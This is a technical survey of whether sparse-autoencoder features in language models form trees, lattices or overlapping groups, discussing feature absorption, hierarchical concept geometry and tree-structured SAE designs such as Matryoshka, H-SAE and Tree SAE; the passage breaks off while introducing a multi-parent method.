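# Overlapping features in language models: whether internal concepts form trees, lattices or overlapping groups

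## Features, activation sets, and how a tree differs from a lattice

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent, usually by breaking the vector down into features. Each feature is a component that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as Arabic script or words that begin with the letter s.

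Current methods produce tens of thousands of features, and a list of them is of limited use without information about how they relate. Some features are more general than others. For example, a feature for birds should fall under a feature for animals. Researchers disagree about the structure these relations form. It may be a tree, in which each specific feature has a single, more general parent; a graph, in which a feature can have several parents; or a lattice, which orders groups of inputs by the attributes they share. Or the features may only form overlapping groups, with no ranking from general to specific.

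### What a feature is

A single neuron, one entry in the activation vector, is a poor unit of study because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

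A leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and if those directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere, and activity along one direction looks like slight activity along its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, because features that seldom occur seldom interfere with each other.

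In this picture, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the weights show how strongly each feature is present. It is harder to define what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against committing to any of them too early. For comparing trees with lattices, it is enough to define a feature as a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable kind of input, together with an equally important rule for when the feature counts as active.

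### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. Its task is to rebuild each vector from a few active features out of a large dictionary. It does so in three steps. The encoder gives every feature a score,

z_i = w_i · x + b_i,

where x is the activation vector and w_i and b_i are a direction and an offset that the SAE learns for feature i. An activation function then turns the scores into activations a_i, most of them zero. Finally the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation:

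x ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n.

Here b is a constant offset and d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. The encoder direction w_i, which can differ from d_i, helps determine when the feature is active. The decoder direction determines what the feature contributes when it is active.

An SAE is trained to keep the reconstruction error small while using few features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. When a dictionary has many more directions than the vector has entries, there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of them, and requiring sparsity narrows the choice.

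The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the mean number of features active on one input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its small open model Gemma-2-2B. One of these has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, so on average a token activates 59 features and the rest are zero.

SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity, and the difference bears on what a feature's inputs look like. A ReLU SAE sets every negative score to zero and leaves positive scores alone. To keep the number of active features down, its training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), with a coefficient λ that sets how hard the penalty bites:

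loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. A Top-K SAE needs no such penalty. It keeps the k highest scores, sets all others to zero, and so never has more than k features active at once.

In a ReLU SAE, each feature's activity depends only on its own score. A Top-K SAE sets a feature to zero, even if its score is positive, when k others score higher. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects the set of inputs that activate a feature. For a ReLU feature, the set fills one side of a flat boundary in activation space. For a Top-K feature, it lies on the positive side of such a boundary but may form several separate pieces, because it excludes inputs on which k other features score higher.

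### A feature as a set of inputs

Nobody reads the meaning of a feature off its direction. In practice researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues take this habit at its word and identify a feature with its activation set,

N_i = { x : a_i(x) > 0 },

the set of all inputs, within some chosen body of text, on which the feature is active. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, use the same cut-off at zero. It treats a faint activation and a very strong one alike, a simplification that is itself in dispute.

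The simplification gives "more general" a precise meaning. Chanin and colleagues define one feature as the parent of another if the parent is active every time the child is, which means the child's activation set lies inside the parent's. Real activations are noisy and inclusion is rarely perfect, so methods for finding hierarchies relax the definition. Shen and colleagues, for instance, require a proposed set of parents to be jointly active on at least some minimum share of the child's inputs, and they apply further tests. Exact inclusion is enough for explaining what trees and lattices are.

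### Four meanings of "overlap"

Papers on this subject use "overlap" for at least four different things, and only some of them are a problem for trees.

Features can overlap in the neurons that carry them, as when one polysemantic neuron is active for both citations and Korean text. This kind of overlap concerns how the model stores features. If an SAE separates the two features, one can still arrange them in a tree or any other structure, whatever neurons they share.

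Features can also overlap on an input, when one token activates many at once. This is compatible with a tree. The word "robin" might activate features for animals, birds and robins, whose activation sets are nested. It may also activate features for English text or for a lower-case initial, which can belong to separate trees. An L0 of 59 is therefore evidence only against the claim that the entire dictionary forms a single tree, since all 59 features would then have to lie on one path from the most general to the most specific.

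Some features may have several parents, which a tree does not allow. A penguin feature could fall under both a feature for birds and a feature for swimming animals, neither of which contains the other, but a tree can place it under only one of them.

In the remaining kind of overlap, a feature belongs to several groups, and the groupings don't imply that any feature is more general than another. A feature for Paris may tend to activate with features for other capital cities in some texts and with features for fashion houses in others. Recording both groupings doesn't require treating "fashion" as a broader version of "Paris". Zhang and colleagues call a set of features that tend to activate together a feature family, and their definition allows two families to share a member.

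The disagreement over trees is about features that have several parents or belong to several groups. Every position in it is compatible with polysemantic neurons and with tokens that activate many features at once.

### The tree condition

A collection of activation sets forms a tree when any two of them are either nested or disjoint. For every pair N_i and N_j, one contains the other or they have no input in common. (The result may have several roots, in which case "forest" is the more exact word.)

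It follows that no feature has more than one direct parent. Suppose a feature C is active on at least one input and two other features, P and Q, both contain it. P and Q then share the inputs of C, so they are not disjoint, and one must lie inside the other. Because this holds for any two such features, all the features that contain C form a single chain, and the smallest of them is C's only direct parent.

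Features' activation sets can cross even when no feature has more than one parent. Suppose a dictionary has only two features, one for feathered animals and one for flying animals. Their sets cross because eagles belong to both, penguins only to the feathered set, and bats only to the flying set. Neither feature is a parent of the other, so a diagram of parents and children shows two unconnected points, which form a forest. A feature with two parents appears only when the dictionary gains one for eagles. A graph with single parents is therefore weaker evidence for a tree than it appears, since the dictionary may lack features for the overlaps.

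Several SAE designs allow each feature only one parent, so they impose a tree rather than find one. Shen and colleagues object that when a child needs several parents to explain it, assigning it to any single parent leaves out a dependency, and that these omissions add up through the hierarchy. How much is lost depends on how often real features need several parents, which is an empirical question.

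### Formal concepts, worked through on four animals

Formal concept analysis is the mathematics of attributes shared across groups. Rudolf Wille founded it in the early 1980s, building on older work on ordered sets. It starts from a table, called the formal context, that records which objects have which attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) writes the context in the standard way as a triple (G, M, I). The objects make up G, the attributes make up M, and I holds every pair (g, m) in which object g has attribute m. Here is a context with four objects and three attributes.

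| | feathers | flies | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | × | |
| penguin | × | | × |
| bat | | × | |
| salmon | | | × |

Two operations, called the derivation operators, map sets of rows to sets of columns and back. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of all attributes that every object in A has. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of all objects that have every attribute in B. So {eagle, penguin}′ = {feathers}, and {feathers}′ = {eagle, penguin}.

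In that example, applying the two operations in turn returns the starting set, but this does not always happen. For instance, {bat}′ = {flies}, but {flies}′ = {eagle, bat}, so starting with only the bat produces a set that also includes the eagle. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so applying both operations to either set returns that same set. The set of objects A is the extent of the concept, and the set of attributes B is its intent.

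The four-animal table has seven formal concepts. The last column lists each concept's direct parents, which are the concepts immediately above it in the ordering by inclusion of extents.

| Extent | Intent | Direct parents |
|---|---|---|
| eagle, penguin, bat, salmon | (none) | (none: this is the top) |
| eagle, penguin | feathers | the top |
| eagle, bat | flies | the top |
| penguin, salmon | swims | the top |
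| eagle | feathers, flies | "feathers" and "flies" |
| penguin | feathers, swims | "feathers" and "swims" |
| (none) | feathers, flies, swims | "eagle" and "penguin" |

Checking the eight possible sets of attributes shows that the list is complete. Seven of them are the intents in the table. The eighth, {flies, swims}, is not an intent. No animal here has both attributes, and an empty set of animals counts as having every attribute because it contains no animal that lacks one. {flies, swims} therefore expands to all three attributes, which form the intent of the bottom concept.

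The bat and the salmon have no concept of their own. The bat differs from the eagle only in lacking feathers, and formal concept analysis builds concepts from attributes that objects have, not from attributes they lack. Adding a column for fur would give the bat its own concept, so the result depends on which attributes the table includes.

The seven concepts and their ordering form the table's concept lattice. It is a lattice because any two concepts have a meet and a join. The meet is the most general concept below both, and its extent is the intersection of their extents. "Feathers" and "flies" have the animal sets {eagle, penguin} and {eagle, bat}, which share only the eagle, so their meet is the concept "eagle". The join is the most specific concept above both, and its extent contains every object that has all the attributes their intents share. "Eagle" and "penguin" share the attribute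 feathers, so their join is "feathers".

The join of two concepts can include objects that are in neither extent. "Feathers" and "flies" have no attribute in common, so their join is the top concept, which includes the salmon, although it has no feathers and does not fly.

Eagle and penguin each have two direct parents, so the lattice is not a tree. The set of feathered animals crosses the set of flying animals at the eagle, and it crosses the set of swimming animals at the penguin. Anyone who wants a tree has to give something up, and there are several ways to do it:

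- Remove whole groups. If "feathers" goes, "flies" and "swims" can stay, because no animal in the table does both. Eagle and penguin then have nothing in common below the top. If "feathers" stays, both "flies" and "swims" must go, and with them the link between eagle and bat and the link between penguin and salmon.
- Keep all the groups but cut parent links, leaving eagle and penguin with one parent each. There are four ways to choose, and each discards two of the four links.
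- Alter the table. Deleting a single cross is enough. If the penguin loses its feathers, the feathered set shrinks to {eagle} and fits neatly inside the flying set. The resulting tree is tidy and contains a false statement about penguins.

Someone building a tree could also make two copies of the attribute that doesn't fit, "feathers on a flier" and "feathers on a swimmer". Every animal then keeps all its attributes, but the tree no longer shows that the two copies are the same attribute.

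### What a lattice adds to a graph

A graph that allows several parents per feature can represent the eagle and the penguin. A lattice must also have, for any two elements, a single most general element that lies under both. Suppose a dictionary has features for feathers, flying, eagles and hawks. In the graph, eagle and hawk both sit under feathers and under flying, and neither sits above the other, so feathers and flying have no such element. A concept lattice adds one, with the extent {eagle, hawk} and the intent {feathers, flies}, whether or not the SAE learned a feature for feathered fliers. Lattices therefore contain combinations of features as well as features. A table with d attributes can have up to 2^d formal concepts, which is eight for three attributes and too many to list for an SAE with thousands of features.

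To apply this to a language model, one has to decide what the rows and columns represent. Zhang and colleagues use inputs as objects and SAE features as attributes, with a cross wherever a feature is active on an input. The extent of a formal concept is then the set of inputs on which all the features in a combination are active. Xiong doesn't use an SAE; his objects are words, such as animal names, and his attributes are properties such as "can fly". Each property has a direction in the model's activation space and a threshold along it.

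In either version, the existence of a concept lattice proves little, because every yes-or-no table has one, even a table filled in at random. When the attribute sets are all nested or disjoint, the lattice is a tree, with an overall top added if the tree lacked one and usually an empty concept at the bottom. Evidence for the lattice view therefore has to show that sets in a real model partly overlap, with neither containing the other, as "feathers" and "flies" do, and that the meets and joins correspond to meaningful groups.

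### Splitting and absorption

Two habits of SAEs complicate any attempt to read such a structure off a dictionary.

Feature splitting happens when a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which responded mainly to letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text, respectively. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more. The broad feature's activation set is roughly the union of the narrow features' sets, which barely overlap. A "starts with s" feature might similarly split into one for capital S and one for lower-case s. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair for the letter L, and they regard the split as mostly harmless because both halves are easy to recognise.

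Feature splitting may sometimes form a tree. But when Bricken and colleagues traced a group of features for mathematical and scientific text through SAEs of increasing size, they found that features merged as well as split, and they described the pattern as more complex than a tree. Their links between features in different SAEs are a looser relation than inclusion between two activation sets in the same SAE.

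Feature absorption is less benign. A general feature fails to activate on inputs where a more specific feature is active, and the specific feature carries the general content instead. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with s and another for words that start with st. Both should be active on "stone", since every st word starts with s. But the st feature can be the only one active on "stone", "stamp" and "still", while the s feature works normally on "sand" and "sun". Someone who inspected the s feature's strongest examples would see only s words and have no reason to suspect that it misses others.

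The pressure for sparsity causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with s" and "starts with st" by two directions of length 1 at right angles, both present at strength 1 in the activation vector for "stone". An SAE that uses both features incurs an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If it tilts the decoder direction of the st feature halfway towards the s direction, that feature alone can reconstruct the vector exactly at strength √2 ≈ 1.41. The s feature can then stay at zero, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41 without increasing the error. In a Top-K SAE, the same change frees one of the k places for another feature.

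Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this happens in training. They built artificial data from four known features and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the known features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The SAE now learned one feature that was active for "0 without 1" and another whose decoder direction was the sum of 0 and 1. It still recovered the two independent features perfectly. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

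Absorption leaves crosses missing from a table of inputs and features. Words starting with "st" are a subset of words starting with "s", but the two activation sets in the SAE are disjoint, so the parent link between them is lost. Absorption can also remove a parent from a child that has two. If a feature for eagles absorbs "flies", the flying set shrinks to the bat and no longer overlaps the feathered set, which leaves the eagle with one parent.

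## The view that features form trees

Researchers who build trees into their methods attribute both splitting and absorption to the lack of hierarchy in standard SAEs. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that standard SAEs treat features as an independent set, although real-world concepts come in levels. Without levels in the dictionary, a specific feature can activate in place of a general one.

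Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from the hierarchy of concepts. Corgis and greyhounds are kinds of dog, and in their view an activation vector cannot encode "corgi" without also encoding "dog". If so, letting the corgi feature fire only when the dog feature fires loses nothing and gives training a usable constraint. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but many of the added features are too specialised to be of general use. The constraint ties each specialised feature to a general one that stays active and interpretable. It also saves computation, because the SAE only has to score the children of active parents.

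A tree is also easy to navigate. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, build one so that a researcher can pick a few named branches and keep only the features below them.

Those who prefer graphs in which a concept can have several parents also accept that "corgi" falls under "dog". The tree view adds that "corgi" has no second direct parent, such as "herding animal", and none of these arguments establishes that. Trees require less computation and are easier to navigate, which are good reasons to use them even if the model's features don't form a tree.

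### The geometric argument

The best-known evidence that a language model itself arranges concepts from general to specific comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the model's last step, in which it assigns a probability to every possible next token. By then the model has turned the preceding text x into a vector λ(x). It also has a fixed vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y depends on the dot product of the two:

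P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Park and colleagues first shift and rescale this space so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it describes, lie at right angles. This does not change the model's predictions.

They associate each attribute w with the set Y(w) of tokens that have it, and call z subordinate to w when Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal token is an animal token. This is the same inclusion test used for parents and children, applied to sets of vocabulary tokens instead of activation sets.

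A direction represents "animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely and leaves other concepts alone. It must not make mammals more likely relative to birds, since it would then be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Every animal token must therefore have the same dot product with the animal direction. If "cat" had a larger dot product than "dog", adding the direction would make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". Park and colleagues prove this, and they show that with a suitable origin all other tokens have a dot product of zero. The shared value gives the direction a natural length, so "animal" becomes a vector that can be added to or subtracted from other vectors. A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are the vectors for the values.

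The result about hierarchy concerns the step from a general concept to a more specific one. In their conference slides on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) state it as

ℓ_w ⊥ (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) whenever z is subordinate to w,

where ℓ_w is the vector for w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to the animal vector. The step from mammal to dog is (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the mammal vector and to the previous step. Each refinement adds something new without changing how much of the general concept is present, so a dog is exactly as much an animal as a bird is.

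Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-3 by estimating vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Choe and colleagues report that in Gemma-2B, the predicted right angles appeared across the WordNet hierarchy, and concepts closer together in WordNet had more similar vectors.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. One reason for concern is that two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. In reply, Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and described the controls added in the second.

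One control pairs each concept with a random parent. The right angles disappear, so high dimension alone doesn't explain them. Another control shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens, so that a "child" might consist of dog, sandwich and running, and its "parent" of the same words plus France, scientist and diamond. The right angles remain even though these groups mean nothing, because set inclusion is enough to produce them when the same tokens go into both estimates. The researchers therefore split the tokens so that the parent and child estimates shared no data. The shuffled groups then lost their right angles, while the real concepts kept them. This is the most informative of the controls. It supports the claim that the orthogonality partly reflects meaning and is partly an artefact of estimation, which is weaker than the claim the original experiments seemed to support.

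*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur together in text. The paper's conference version, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, uses this to prove that the main directions of variation in word2vec embeddings (older word vectors learned from neighbouring words) separate broad branches before finer ones. The same pattern appears in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. On this account, the hierarchy is real but does not require exactly orthogonal directions or any mechanism in the model devoted to hierarchy. The study used symmetric subtrees extracted from WordNet, so its test cases were already trees.

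Park and colleagues' geometry is evidence that concepts are ordered from general to specific, but it doesn't show whether each concept has only one parent, as a tree requires. The orthogonality relation holds equally well for a concept with two parents. Let "bird" be (1, 0), "swimmer" (0, 1) and "penguin" (1, 1). The step from bird to penguin is (0, 1), at right angles to "bird", and the step from swimmer to penguin is (1, 0), at right angles to "swimmer". Their definition of subordination also permits two parents, since one set of tokens can lie inside many others. They give an example of two contrasts that cut across each other, bird against mammal and living in a house against living in water, neither of which is subordinate to the other.

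It also describes only the output end of the model. Park and colleagues say they do not address the model's internal structure, where researchers usually train SAEs. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the same question in intermediate layers and for names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an instance of "baseball player".

### Matryoshka SAEs encourage levels

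Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Like the Russian dolls, its dictionaries sit inside one another. Cao and colleagues trained a four-level version for comparison with their own design. Its smallest dictionary has 1,536 features, the next consists of those and 3,072 more, and the largest contains all 24,576. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the features outside it:

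loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + ‖x − x̂_3‖² + ‖x − x̂_4‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from dictionary m. (Training adds a small term to revive features that have stopped firing.) The smallest dictionary must cover the whole range of text with few features, which favours broad ones. Later features can fill in details.

This discourages absorption, because absorption now adds to the reconstruction error. In the earlier example of "stone", with its two directions of length 1, suppose the s feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the st feature only to a larger one. If the st feature absorbs the s direction and the s feature does not fire, the larger dictionary can still reconstruct "stone" perfectly, but the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of it and has a squared error of 2. If the s feature fires, that error falls to 1.

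Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy. According to Cao and colleagues, the SAEs learned the parent and child features correctly and showed no absorption. Cao and colleagues also ran their own comparison, in which Matryoshka SAEs did clearly better than a Top-K SAE on splitting and absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs also had few composed features, such as a single feature for red triangles where separate features for "red" and "triangle" would be enough.

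A Matryoshka SAE does not assign parents to features. Muchane and colleagues point out that it changes the training objective but leaves the features as a flat set. Researchers have to look for parent-child pairs after training by comparing activations, and they may find that a feature from the largest dictionary is active only where several features from the smallest are all active. The design therefore encourages levels of generality, but the features could form either a tree or a graph in which some features have several parents.

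### A small dictionary under every feature

Muchane and colleagues build the parent into the architecture of their H-SAE, which is distinct from the similarly named HSAE of Luo and colleagues (2026). The H-SAE implements the geometry of Park and colleagues in a network. If "corgi" is the "dog" vector plus a refinement that lies in its own small subspace, then an SAE can have one feature for "dog" and a small dictionary for the refinements.

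For each activation vector, the H-SAE goes through these steps:

1. A top-level Top-K SAE scores its features, of which there are up to about 16,000 in the examples shown, and keeps the 32 highest.
2. Each of those 32 features has its own small SAE, called an expert. The H-SAE projects the activation vector down to the expert's subspace, which has four or eight dimensions.
3. The expert scores its 16 or 64 subfeatures and keeps only the highest.
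4. The H-SAE maps the result back to the full space and adds it to the top-level reconstruction.

The reconstruction is thus a sum over the active top-level features j, each contributing a general part and a refinement:

x̂ = Σ_j ( z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(D_j x) ),

where z_j and d_j are the activation and decoder direction of feature j, and D_j and U_j are the projections into its subspace and back. The training loss includes the error of this reconstruction and, with a weight of 0.1, the error of the top level alone. Without that second term, the top-level features might serve only to switch experts on. Two smaller penalties discourage redundant features and encourage specialisation.

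The researchers trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAE reconstructed these vectors better than a standard Top-K SAE with the same number of top-level features, and the version with 64 subfeatures per expert matched a standard SAE that took four times as much compute to run. Absorption was lower and grew more slowly as the dictionary widened.

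Muchane and colleagues also tested for features duplicated across languages, such as one for the English full stop and another for the French. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16 with the H-SAE, and by 9.8 with the standard SAE. The difference was smaller with the H-SAE for all six language pairs. The gain is modest, and the English and French sets still differ by about half the maximum.

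The learned groups are often easy to understand. One top-level feature responds to marriage, and its subfeatures include divorce and engagement. Another responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a subfeature for Stanford.

Stanford is both a university and a place in the Bay Area, but each subfeature in the H-SAE belongs to only one expert. To record both relations, the H-SAE would have to learn a second Stanford subfeature under a feature for universities, and nothing would mark the two as the same. The one-parent limit applies only to subfeatures, so the H-SAE could instead leave "university" to the top level, where 32 features can be active together and overlap freely.

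The limit on siblings is stricter. Each expert keeps only its highest-scoring subfeature, so two subfeatures of the same parent can never be active on the same token. Muchane and colleagues derive this from the polytope picture, in which a specific concept sits at one corner of its category. This suits dog breeds fairly well, but it suits their airport feature less well. The subfeatures of that feature include one for US airports and one for airport size, and a sentence can easily be about the size of a US airport.

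### How Tree SAE assigns a parent

Cao and colleagues first criticize the usual test for identifying parent features. The test, which they call activation coverage, is the relaxed form of inclusion between activation sets. In their SAEs, it produced pairs of features with no common meaning. One feature was active on 20% of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it covered most other features perfectly. Another responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children included a feature for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on those words.

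They therefore add a requirement on the decoder directions. They train a linear classifier to recognise the tokens on which the child is active and take its weight vector, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The reconstruction score of a pair is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

so it is high only if both features help to build the child's concept. The time feature scores well as a parent of more specific time features and poorly as a parent of the political one. This requirement isn't sufficient alone either. A feature for numerical prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", aligned better with the direction for "Monday" than the time feature did. Coverage is needed to rule it out.

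Tree SAE tries to secure both properties during training. It arranges features in two or four layers and gives each feature exactly one parent in an earlier layer, or none, in which case the feature hangs from an imaginary root. A gate then multiplies the child's activation by 1 if the parent is active and by 0 if it is not:

a_child → a_child × 1(a_parent > 0).

The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. The parent therefore has to reduce the error before its children contribute, which pushes its direction towards the concepts the children represent.

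A child feature with a badly chosen parent may never fire. At intervals during training, an algorithm finds features that have not fired for 10 million tokens and moves them to other parents. It favours parents with a large accumulated loss relative to the number of children they already have, because additional children are most useful there. The algorithm does not consider what the features mean. It might move a feature under "time" instead of "politics" because of where the error was, and the feature then learns something that fits its new position.

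Cao and colleagues trained the SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composed features, and better at reconstruction. To measure hierarchy, they sampled 100 parents and counted how often both parent and child ranked among the five features best aligned with the child's direction d*. Tree SAE produced substantially more such pairs than the other designs.

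That last result needs some caution, because the measure gives higher scores for the alignment that Tree SAE's loss promotes. The gate also makes inclusion useless as evidence. If the algorithm placed a general feature for swimming under "birds", the gate would switch it off for salmon and dolphins, leaving a feature for swimming birds that fitted under its parent.

### Can low overlap between siblings be evidence for a tree?

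Tree SAE, unlike the H-SAE, lets features with the same parent fire together. Cao and colleagues report that these siblings seldom do, with an average co-activation rate below 3.0% in both the two-layer and the four-layer version. They count this as a success because, they argue, siblings that often fired together would represent the same concept and the hierarchy would lack diversity.

A high rate can mean duplication, but it can also mean that two different concepts apply to the same input. If a feature for animals has children for "feathered" and "swims", both children should be active on the penguin. Treating overlap as redundancy therefore worsens the score of a dictionary that represents the penguin correctly.

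The figure is also hard to interpret without a chance level, which the SAE's settings keep low. In the two-layer version with an L0 of 32, about 26 of the 6,144 first-layer features and 6 of the 18,432 second-layer features are active on a token. If every first-layer feature had the same number of children, it would have three. The 26 active parents would then have 78 children, of which about six would be active, so a child would be active on roughly one in 13 of the tokens where its parent is active. Two statistically independent siblings would both be active on about 0.6% of the parent's tokens, or on 7.7% of the tokens where one of them is active. A rate of 3% would be well above chance on the first measure and well below it on the second. Cao and colleagues describe their measure only as an average co-activation rate, which doesn't show which of the two they used.

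The researchers found some overlap elsewhere in the same study. When they plotted the children of three parent features, one child's direction pointed away from its own cluster of activations. They say such failures often occur because the children's activations overlap or because the plot cannot separate them, and they treat the result as noise.

More importantly, a low rate of overlap between siblings does not rule out second parents, because a second parent would show up as overlap between branches. For example, a child of "birds" might also belong under "swimmers". About 26 first-layer features are active on the same token, so a child's activation set may well lie inside several of theirs, but Tree SAE records only the one that controls the gate. To test for overlap, researchers would need to train the SAE without the gate and count how many general features contain each specific one,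 using a criterion that also requires some shared meaning.

### Trees built after training

One can also arrange the features of an existing SAE into a tree. Winnicki and colleagues do this with public SAEs for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model, each with about 65,000 features. They run the SAEs on a biology textbook and use a history textbook and a geology textbook to filter out features that respond to any textbook prose. They then build the tree from short verbal descriptions of the remaining features.

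The method turns every description into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and links features that are among each other's nearest neighbours. It then splits the collection recursively, down to single features. At each node it picks a few starting features that are far apart and assigns the others to the nearest one, favouring groups that remain connected. If a group is too diffuse, the method restarts it from a different feature. A summarising step labels each group using examples near its centre, at its extremes and just outside its boundary.

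The result is a tree whatever the features are like, because each split puts every feature into exactly one group. A feature described as "oxygen transport in blood" has to go with either respiration or circulation. The parents are labelled groups with no direction in activation space and no activation set of their own, so the tree doesn't show whether one of the model's features includes another.

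Winnicki and colleagues value the tree for navigating the features and compressing crowded diagrams, and they let a researcher combine several branches when a question spans them. They also build a graph of which features occur together in the text, which reveals "bridge" concepts that connect neighbouring topics. When compressing a diagram, their method does not merge two features that interact on the sentence under study, however close they are in the tree. They conclude that work on a full SAE inventory should begin with a filter for the relevant domain rather than a hierarchy.

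Muchane and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, who built the two gated designs, concede less on this point. Muchane and colleagues list imperfect reconstruction and some features that are hard to interpret, and they wonder whether dictionary learning itself is at fault. They do not discuss concepts that need two parents. Cao and colleagues come closer to the issue. They admit that Tree SAE has many dead features, which never fire, and they blame its "rigid structure". They also acknowledge that some of its parent-child pairs fail their own reconstruction test. They suggest a softer gate, which would presumably let a child fire to some extent when its parent is inactive. The child would then depend less on its parent but would still have only one. Shen and colleagues, who compared tree methods with one that allows several parents, attribute the main loss to that limit.

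## The view that a feature can have several parents

When researchers link features after training and don't limit the number of parents, some features end up with several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found this when drawing trees of features in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs of increasing size on a small language model, then linked a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next larger one if the two had similar activations on the tokens where the larger SAE's feature was active. The links often didn't form a tree, because one feature could be linked to several features in the smaller SAE. For their diagrams, the researchers kept only the most similar parent, and they acknowledge that this hides some of the structure. They don't count the features with several parents, and the links run between separately trained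 SAEs, not between features of a single Matryoshka SAE.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) counted links between parent and child features in SAEs trained on images instead of text, using the output of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They linked two features if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighted by how strongly the child fired, and removed direct links between features already connected through other features. A Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had 1,683 links among 1,012 features, averaged over three training runs. A forest always has fewer links than features, so some of these features must have several parents. An ordinary Top-K SAE had 3,011 links among 2,120 features, so the nesting isn't responsible for the multiple parents.

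Such counts can include spurious parents. Grandien and colleagues report that one typical failure of the hierarchies they extracted is grouping features that merely happen to fire together. Cao and colleagues saw the same problem in text when they identified parents by coverage alone. Testing one pair of features at a time also can't show whether a second parent contributes anything that the first does not.

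### Choosing the parents together

Shen and colleagues make the most direct case that a feature can have several parents. Their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), published in September 2026, allows each feature zero to three parents and chooses them as a set.

A test that checks each link separately can accept too many parents or too few, and neither mistake is visible from a single link. For example, it might accept "bird", "feathered", "swimmer" and "animal" as parents of a penguin feature, although "animal" is really a grandparent and "feathered" may duplicate "bird". It could also reject "swimmer" because "swimmer" explains too little of the penguin feature by itself, even though "bird" and "swimmer" together explain most of it.

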